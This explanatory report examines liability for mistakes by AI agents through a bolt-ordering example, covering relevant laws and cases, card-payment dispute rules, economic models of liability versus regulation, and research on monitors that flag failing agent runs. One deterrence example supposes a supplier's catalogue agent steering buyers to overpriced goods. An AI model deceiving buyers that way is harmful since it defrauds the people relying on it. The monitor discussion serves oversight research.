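Assembly Bill 316, California's rule against blaming an autonomous AI, doesn't make anyone newly liable or require anyone to keep records. If the company sued the catalogue agent's supplier in California, the supplier could still argue that the planning agent would have ordered 400 units anyway, that nobody could have foreseen such an order, or that the company's checking agent should have caught it. Each argument depends on what happened during the run, so the side with better records will have an easier time supporting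 or refuting it.

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 would have required organisations to assess the impact of high-risk systems in advance. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law grew out of a March proposal. According to Kolhe, that proposal moved the emphasis from impact assessments to transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights, with the state's attorney general as the only enforcer. Like the 2024 act, the new law concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, so it does not cover purchases of goods such as bolts.

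### A chatbot's promise in British Columbia

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a tribunal had to decide who was responsible for an automated system's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada did not grant the reduction after travel, and it refused to pay.

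Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

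The deciding evidence was Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which contradicted another page on Air Canada's site. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy, and it offered no information about how the chatbot worked.

The tribunal could hold Air Canada responsible without knowing who had configured and authorised its chatbot, or which step inside the chatbot had failed. It had the chatbot's words, the correct policy and a customer who had reasonably relied on the words. Kolhe takes the case to show that the airline lacked a record of configuration and authorisation, but better authorisation records would probably not have changed the result.

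In a dispute over the bolts, the message "24 euros each" could serve as evidence, as the screenshot did for Moffatt. The company would have a weaker case than Moffatt, though, because a court may expect a professional buyer to check the unit of sale, and the company had assigned its own agent to check the order. The Moffatt decision also came from a small claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

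### How card payments combine the two

Card payments have long combined a check beforehand with liability afterwards:

1. The shop sends the card details and the amount to the cardholder's bank.
2. The bank checks the card, the account and any signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment within seconds.
3. The money moves between the banks later.
4. If the cardholder disputes the payment, the banks consult the transaction record, and fixed rules determine who bears the loss.

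Those rules often assign the loss to whoever skipped a check. Since 2015, if a criminal in the United States copies a chip card and uses the copy at a terminal that cannot read chips, the card networks generally make the shop's side pay. The networks can assign the loss without finding the criminal, and shops have a good reason to buy terminals that read chips.

In Europe, the Payment Services Directive of 2015 similarly requires a bank, in general, to authenticate the customer before an electronic payment. For online payments, the bank must also tie the authentication to a specific amount and payee. If the customer later denies having authorised the payment, the bank has to prove that it was authenticated and accurately recorded. A record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the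 customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P recommends a model of this kind for AI agents. The document responds to a request for comments from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on its proposed practices for AI. It gives the view of one practitioner, who has patent applications in this area, and not the Board's position. Erik P uses the example of a cash machine, where a customer can withdraw 200 dollars from another bank's machine on a Saturday with just a card and PIN, and the banks settle on Monday using the record. Erik P argues that people cannot watch every agent in real time, so software should verify five things at the moment of each action: identity, provenance, consent, authorisation and liability. Every action would leave a tamper-evident receipt.

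An earlier submission to NIST, attached to the response, adds that a credential would be valid only for one exact configuration of model, tools and settings, so that nobody could get approval for one agent and run another. Refused requests would leave receipts too. A failed check would stop a payment, while in a robot it would switch off the motors but keep the sensors running.

A cash machine is an imperfect analogy because the customer chooses the amount, whereas an agent chooses the action itself. Once the bank has confirmed who the customer is and that the account holds enough money, it has almost nothing left to check. The bolt payment passed its credential check and could have met the other conditions too: the price message came from the catalogue agent, the buyer had not withdrawn consent, and a responsible party could have been on file. Only a rule requiring a person to confirm payments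 of that size would have stopped it.

An ordinary card dispute would not have helped the company either, because the company had authorised the payment and the seller had filled the order as written. The catalogue agent's supplier made the mistake, but it was not a party to the card transaction.

Erik P's receipt would preserve more than a card record does, including fingerprints of the inputs that influenced the action. If somebody had kept the messages, an investigator could check them against the fingerprints and find the missing pack size. But card networks also have a rulebook that binds every participating bank and shop and determines who pays in each kind of dispute. The proposed credential lists a developer, a deployer and an operator as responsible parties, and without such a rulebook they could argue indefinitely over who should pay the 9,504 euros.

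## Preventing errors or answering for them: the arguments

Card networks check payments beforehand and settle disputes afterwards. A company that runs agents can also do both, but it has to decide how much effort to put into each. Computer scientists were arguing about that balance long before language models could act. Some would let most actions through and hold somebody to account when one goes wrong, while others would block bad actions beforehand, even if that also blocks some good ones.

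### The case for letting most actions through

Most front doors would not keep out a determined burglar. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued in *Usable Security* (2009) that the main protection for a house is the burglar's chance of going to jail, which is small but large enough to make burglary unprofitable. He wanted computer security to rely on the same deterrent. His *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004) explains why people don't just buy better locks. Banks know how to make a safe deposit box very secure, but the boxes are expensive and inconvenient, so people use them only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace.

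*Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, 2008) made a similar case about personal data, using the 1970 American law on credit reports as its model. Credit bureaus may analyse people's finances almost without limit, but lenders and employers may use the results only for decisions about credit or jobs. A lender that refuses a loan must identify the data behind the refusal. Consumers can demand corrections, and anyone who breaks the rules faces penalties.

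The argument has four premises:

1. Rules written in advance cannot separate good uses from bad ones without blocking much that is good.
2. People can detect misuse and trace it to a party.
3. Somebody can punish that party or undo the act.
4. Punishment and repair together keep the remaining harm tolerable.

The last premise depends partly on deterrence, which works on a calculating wrongdoer if:

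probability of being caught × penalty > gain

Suppose a dishonest supplier can gain 2,000 euros by having its catalogue agent steer buyers towards overpriced bolts, and buyers catch one such supplier in ten. A penalty of 15,000 euros then has an expected cost of 1,500 euros, so cheating is profitable. It would become unprofitable if the penalty rose to 25,000 euros, for an expected cost of 2,500 euros, or if the penalty stayed the same and buyers caught one supplier in five, for an expected cost of 3,000 euros.

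### Good and bad uses that look alike

Feigenbaum and colleagues support the first premise with an example from copyright law. Under some conditions, a researcher may copy a short passage without permission, but has to read the work first to know whether those conditions apply. Requiring a justification before anyone can read the work would therefore block legitimate uses as well as illegitimate ones.

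Emergencies create the same difficulty. A doctor may urgently need the records of another practice's patient, which she normally has no right to see. Feigenbaum and colleagues would let her see them if she gives her medical ID and a reason, and would log the access and audit such logs regularly. A purchasing agent might need to exceed its spending limit at night because a pump has failed and the workshop is flooding. But while the doctor risks her career if she invents an emergency, the agent risks nothing, and it can write a plausible reason for almost any purchase in a second. So the arrangement would need a person who answers for the agent's reasons.

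The premise is also much weaker for actions an agent never needs. A coding agent rarely has a good reason to delete a live database, so a rule against it blocks almost nothing useful. Permissive access makes the most sense where a harmful action looks legitimate at the time. The bolt order looked legitimate because a company with a large job might well spend 9,600 euros on bolts.

### Blaming the right party often enough

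Tracing errors is still unreliable when a model has to do it from the log alone. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CatchBench* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the decisive step in only 45 to 50 per cent of failed runs. Deterrence can still work to some extent, because it requires identifying the responsible party rather than the exact step, and a higher penalty can make up for a lower chance of being caught.

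Wrongful blame does more damage. Feigenbaum and colleagues define punishment as leaving violators worse off than they would have been without the violation. A supplier that is equally likely to pay whether or not it was careful has no reason to be careful. The condition should therefore read:

(chance of penalty if careless − chance of penalty if careful) × penalty > saving from carelessness

Suppose carelessness saves a supplier 2,000 euros and investigators blame half of the careless suppliers. If they never blame a careful one, any penalty above 4,000 euros is enough to deter carelessness. If they also blame 30 per cent of the careful ones, carelessness raises the chance of blame by only 20 percentage points, and the penalty has to exceed 10,000 euros. A careful supplier would then face an expected loss of more than 3,000 euros and might reasonably leave the market.

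Better records can increase that difference, but the parties have to set them up in advance. The intrusion at Hugging Face also showed that just finding out who ran the agents can take a long time, even when that party keeps good records and comes forward.

### Accountability needs a check of its own

Lampson would deal with anonymous attackers by accepting risky input only from parties that somebody can punish. He concedes that this is itself a form of access control, because someone has to check that the sender is accountable enough before the first message gets through.

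He still sees a big practical difference, because this check can put very few limits on what the sender does next. In the bolt purchase, the company might require every catalogue agent to carry a credential that names its supplier and confirms a contract covering wrong prices. The bad price would still get through and the bolts would still arrive, but the finance director would know whom to call and could point to a promise to pay.

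People also want to deal with parties they know nothing about. Lampson proposes using two separate machines for this. The "green" machine holds everything important and accepts input only from accountable sources. The "red" machine accepts input from anyone, holds nothing its owner would mind losing, and returns to a known state when something breaks. He admits that nobody yet knows how to let users control the flow of information between the two without losing too much security. For example, a company could run an unknown developer's price-comparison agent on a red machine with no access to money. But the company would still want to use the prices the agent found, and a wrong price such as "24 euros each" could pass to the green machine as easily as a correct one.

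### Punishing someone who can pay, or undoing the act

An agent has no money to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a person or an organisation. A penalty can sometimes be imposed without a court, or even without knowing who the offender is. Lampson suggests that people who e-mail strangers attach "optional postage", a link that a trusted third party has certified. If the recipient clicks it, the sender gives a dollar to charity. An honest sender rarely pays, but someone who sends a million unwanted messages may pay a great deal. *Accountability and Identifiability* likewise counts automatic penalties as a form of accountability.

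Suppliers of agents could similarly leave a deposit with a third party, which would pay out whenever a price lacked its unit of sale. The deposit has to be large enough, because a supplier with 1,000 euros on deposit and no other assets has little reason to worry about causing a loss of 9,504 euros. Since the supplier has to leave the deposit before it may do business, this arrangement combines accountability with a check beforehand.

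Undoing the act avoids the question of punishment. Lampson calls undoing the financial system's main tool for security. If the seller of the bolts took back the 396 surplus boxes for a 20 per cent fee, the company would recover 7,603.20 of its 9,504 euros without proving who made the mistake.

Lampson also notes that undoing does not help with secrecy. If an agent sends a customer's medical file to the wrong address, the company can restore its own records but cannot make the recipient forget the file. Speed also makes errors harder to undo. Even in 2004 a compromised computer could spread harm to many others within seconds. If a planning agent placed one wrong order per second and nobody noticed for an hour, it would place 3,600, and a supplier might not accept that many returns. A company can hold payments for an hour or limit the number of orders per day, so that there is time to cancel.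 Both measures are sensible, but they restrict the agent before any error has come to light.

### Mistakes that nobody profits from

The catalogue agent's supplier gained nothing when the pack size went missing. Penalties deter burglars by outweighing the temptation to steal, but there was no temptation behind this error, so that kind of deterrence seems irrelevant to it.

However, the supplier did decide how thoroughly to test the agent, and a penalty can influence that decision. If another round of tests costs 300 euros and would probably prevent one claim of 9,504 euros a year, a supplier that would have to pay the claim has good reason to run the tests. Liability can therefore reduce honest errors, but only those that a responsible party could prevent at reasonable cost. It does not prevent errors that careful testing would have missed, such as one caused by a misleading photograph on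 a seller's page. After such an error, accountability can still provide compensation for the victim and help the supplier learn from what happened, and the company has to decide whether that is enough.

Weitzner and colleagues would accept some errors. They argue that perfect compliance is the wrong standard, since most people follow most laws most of the time even though enforcement is imperfect. Accepting some errors is reasonable for copied songs and mistaken bolt orders, but harder for an agent that controls a radiation machine.

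### The case for checks first

A check beforehand can stop an error before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't depend on finding a culprit, going to court or having a defendant who can pay. Lampson accepts much of this argument for national security, where avoiding mistakes matters more because the losses are greater and no police or courts are available to punish attackers. The same reasoning applies to an agent that could release private records, spoil a batch of medicine or act for a company that might be bankrupt by the time of a trial.

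The bolt purchase shows the main weakness of this position, because the order was wrong even though all the permissions were correct. The obvious remedy is to have a person approve more of the actions, but this tends to wear the person out. Lampson wrote that users' most common understanding of security is "Say OK to any question about security". Weitzner and colleagues describe P3P, a technical standard that could have let web users decide on every request for their data. They thought so many decisions would overwhelm people, especially if each had to cover all possible future uses.

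The numbers are also discouraging for checking agents' actions in advance. If 20 actions in 10,000 are wrong, an approver sees 499 correct actions for each mistake. Automated checks raise false alarms. Nian and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent for the Aegis filter. At that rate, 10,000 actions would cause about 120 needless interruptions, or six for every actual error, even if the filter caught all 20 errors.

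Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest approving totals instead of single payments. In a game with thousands of tiny purchases, a player would set a limit on total spending and get a warning only above it. They add that there was not yet a formal theory of what such a limit can and cannot protect against. For the bolt company, a limit would mean fewer questions, but a single wrong order could still fall below it.

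Strict checks may also become looser over time. People with too little access complain immediately because they cannot work, while excess access usually goes unnoticed until an audit or an attack. The complaints therefore create pressure to loosen the checks, and Lampson observes that tight security usually leads first to paralysis and then to weak security. A busy buyer may likewise loosen the checks on an agent that keeps asking for permission.

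Finally, rule writers cannot foresee every harmful combination of permitted actions. Feigenbaum and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody can write complete rules for new online services while people still disagree about what counts as appropriate use. Much of what agents do is equally new, so the first rules for them will probably have gaps.

### When liability works and when prior rules work better

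Economists of law have studied the same choice for factories, drivers and doctors. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether society does better to make parties pay for harm or to regulate their behaviour in advance. Applied to agents, they look roughly like this:

| Factor | Liability afterwards works better if | Rules beforehand work better if |
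|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Suppliers and users understand their own risks best | A regulator knows of risks that they overlook |
| Ability to pay | The responsible party can cover the loss | The loss could exceed everything it owns |
| Chance of escaping a claim | Victims notice the harm and can trace it | The harm is hard to trace, or spread thinly over many people |
| Administrative cost | Errors are rare and easy to investigate | Checks are cheap and investigations expensive |

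Liability suits the bolts case fairly well. The supplier understands its agent better than a government inspector would, and it could probably pay 9,504 euros. One company bears the whole loss, so it has a good reason to complain. If the agent had instead disclosed a little private information about each of a million people, few of them would notice and fewer would sue. In the working-paper version, Shavell concluded that direct regulation should play an important part in controlling activities that endanger health or the environment.

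Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned part of this into mathematics. A party that is liable for harm chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

- p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises.
- q is the probability that somebody sues after an accident.
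- h is the harm.
- y is what the party owns, so min(h, y) is the most that it can actually pay.

For society, the right sum is x + p(x) × h. The two sums are equal when q is 1 and the party can pay for all the harm. Otherwise, the party usually spends too little on care.

Suppose each of a supplier's errors costs a customer 12,000 euros, and a test costing 600 euros a year would lower the yearly chance of an error by 10 percentage points. The test is worth doing because it would save 1,200 euros a year in expected losses. But if only 40 per cent of customers claimed, the supplier itself would expect to save only 480 euros and would skip the test. It would also skip the test if every customer claimed but it had only 5,000 euros to pay them, because it would then expect to save only 500 euros.

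A regulator could require the test, but in Shavell's model it knows only the average risk, not each party's, so it sets the same rule for everyone. If half the suppliers can cause losses of 12,000 euros and the other half only 2,000, the test prevents an average expected loss of 700 euros per supplier. The test costs 600, so the regulator will require it. Each lower-risk supplier then spends 600 euros to prevent an expected loss of 200.

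Shavell's main result is that using both methods together is often best. The law can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, and those whose activities are most dangerous will exceed it to avoid paying for harm. For catalogue agents, the standard might require every price to include its unit of sale, which is cheap for all suppliers. Suppliers selling to hospitals or aircraft makers would then test more thoroughly for fear of claims.

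This does not hold at the extremes. Liability adds nothing to the standard if suppliers hardly ever face claims or own almost nothing, and it is enough on its own if they always face claims and can pay in full. Compulsory insurance might help with suppliers that cannot pay, although a fully insured supplier has less reason to be careful unless the insurer can see how the supplier tests its agents.

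Shavell also considers the case where a regulator knows something the parties do not. An agency that collects incident reports from hundreds of companies might discover that a particular model often drops units from prices, while each supplier has seen the problem once and thinks it was bad luck. The suppliers would underestimate the risk, so even perfect liability would not make them careful enough.

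### An illustrative cost comparison

An invented example can show how the choice depends on the size of the loss and whether it can be reversed. Suppose a company's agents perform 10,000 actions and 20 go wrong. Tighter approval would cost 0.50 euros per action, about one minute of a clerk's time, and would stop 8 of the 20 errors. Alternatively, the company could record everything for 0.05 euros per action and investigate each error for 100 euros.

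Suppose first that an error costs 500 euros and that, with good records, the company can reverse 80 per cent of the loss:

- Approval: 10,000 × 0.50 + 12 × 500 = 11,000 euros
- Recording: 10,000 × 0.05 + 20 × 100 + 20 × 500 × 0.2 = 4,500 euros

Now suppose that an error costs 50,000 euros and nobody can reverse any of it:

- Approval: 10,000 × 0.50 + 12 × 50,000 = 605,000 euros
- Recording: 10,000 × 0.05 + 20 × 100 + 20 × 50,000 = 1,002,500 euros

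In the first case, doing nothing would cost 10,000 euros, assuming that the company could not reverse any errors without records. Approval is worse, because the company pays 5,000 euros to prevent losses of 4,000. In the second case, recording is slightly worse than doing nothing, unless the investigations help prevent later errors, a benefit these figures leave out.

Whether errors can be reversed matters more here than how large the losses are. If the company could reverse 80 per cent of the 50,000-euro errors, recording would cost 202,500 euros and would again be the better choice. When losses are large, the running costs hardly matter, and the better method is the one that removes the larger share of the loss. Approval removes 40 per cent in this example, so recording is better if the company can reverse clearly more than that.

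Most companies have both kinds of action. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible and account for 5 of the 20 errors, at 50,000 euros each. The other 15 errors cost 500 euros each, and the company can reverse 80 per cent of that if it has records. Approval again stops 40 per cent of errors of either kind:

| Policy | Total cost in euros |
|---|---|
| Record everything, approve nothing | 254,000 |
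| Approve everything, record nothing | 159,500 |
| Record everything, approve everything | 157,600 |
| Record everything, approve only the 500 irreversible actions | 154,050 |

The last policy is the cheapest, and it requires the clerk's approval for one action in twenty. The clerk might also check more carefully and stop more than 40 per cent of the errors, which would matter far more than the few thousand euros saved on approvals. The hard part is identifying the irreversible actions in advance. A purchase of bolts, for example, may be reversible only until somebody cuts them to size.

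### Before, during and after a run

Nian and colleagues don't accept that a company has to choose, because different information is available at different times. They describe three kinds of mechanism, which they call detect, enforce and recover:

| When | What it can examine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment (detect) | Code, settings and permissions | What the agents will actually do |
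| During the run (enforce) | Each action as it happens, with the power to stop it | Anything outside the system it controls |
| Afterwards (recover) | All the surviving evidence, from several systems | Evidence that nobody recorded or protected |

Their example is an agent that reads customer records and sends an e-mail. The next day the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed something it should not have. A review before deployment could have found that the e-mail tool kept no proper log and that the query for customer records had no way to require approval. A filter during the run could have held the e-mail for a person to read and saved a signed record of the decision. An auditor could then use that record to work out which policy the e-mail broke and who had approved it.

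Nian and colleagues agree that blocking harmful actions matters, but argue that somebody still has to explain why the system blocked one action, allowed another or let a person overrule it. This is their reply to the objection that blocking a harmful action matters more than explaining it later. Even a company that relied entirely on accountability would need software that records every action as it happens, and making that software also refuse the most dangerous requests would take little extra work.

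None of the three is very reliable yet. Zhao and colleagues tested automated reviews before deployment on 1,187 agent configurations, where the task was to find permissions the agent didn't need. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a method that finds every needless permission and raises no false alarms. Simply flagging every permission scored 0.60, a scanner with five rules scored 0.65, and a language model scored 0.70. One set of configurations always listed the necessary permission first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item got a perfect score there, but it would be useless to a company whose lists are in a different order.

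### Using records to stop a run in progress

Hu and colleagues want records to do more than explain harm afterwards. Agents often take actions that nobody can reverse, so they propose to read the record while it is growing and interrupt the run if it seems to be heading for failure. Their experimental monitor works as follows:

1. A language model examines sample logs and writes a converter, which turns each step into a record with fixed fields such as the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. The converter is ordinary software, so no language model has to judge the run later.
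2. A small trained component sorts each record into one of a limited number of event types. It learns the types from failed and successful runs, and nobody defines them by hand.
3. The monitor reads the sequence of events so far and gives a score for the risk of failure within a fixed number of steps.

They compared several versions of the last part. Two were neural networks, which are flexible but hard to inspect. Two used a finite-state machine, a model that is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them as events occur. A person can look at the runs that reach a state and describe what those runs have in common.

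The tests covered four benchmarks, including web tasks, customer service and work in a computer terminal. The measure reflected both how many warnings were right and how many approaching failures the monitor found. All the trained monitors did much better than chance and beat a leading language model that read the run so far without special training.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, the states of one finite-state machine included these:

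| What the agent was doing | Risk score | Average position in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to the home page early on | 0.86 | 25 per cent |
| Clicking repeatedly without typing | 0.52 | 40 per cent |
| Searching for the wrong thing | 0.51 | 25 per cent |
| Going back several pages to correct its course | 0.09 | 83 per cent |
| Making a search that fits the task | 0.04 | 50 per cent |

These descriptions make sense, and a warning a quarter of the way through leaves time to act. But the risk is often too low to justify stopping the run automatically. In customer service, the riskiest state the researchers trusted had a score of 0.36. If that score is a fair estimate of the probability of failure, stopping all runs that reached that state would interrupt almost two runs that were not about to fail for each one that was. A person could review the warnings instead, but that brings back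 the problem of tired approvers.

Hu and colleagues also scored the monitor's warnings on runs that had already finished, so they did not test whether interrupting a run would have reduced the harm. The monitor learned to recognise the last steps before a run failed, but the irreversible act may come much earlier. If an agent makes a payment in step 5 and fails in step 30, the warning must come before step 5 to prevent the payment.

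Zhao and colleagues give another reason for caution. They tested early-warning methods on two sets of runs, scoring each method by the probability that it ranks a failing run above a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing. On programming tasks, a method based on how the steps depended on one another scored 0.74 after a quarter of the run. But failed runs in this set tended to be shorter, and a flexible model that used only size reached 0.79. A company could not use this signal so early, because nobody watching a live run knows when a quarter of it has passed. On customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70, the level they had set for a useful warning, even with the whole run available.

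These methods mostly used the structure of a run. Hu and colleagues' monitor also uses the text of each step, so it may do better. But any advantage would have to come from signs of trouble in that text, and the bolt purchase had hardly any such signs. No error messages, repeated clicks or abandoned searches occurred before the payment agent paid 9,600 euros.
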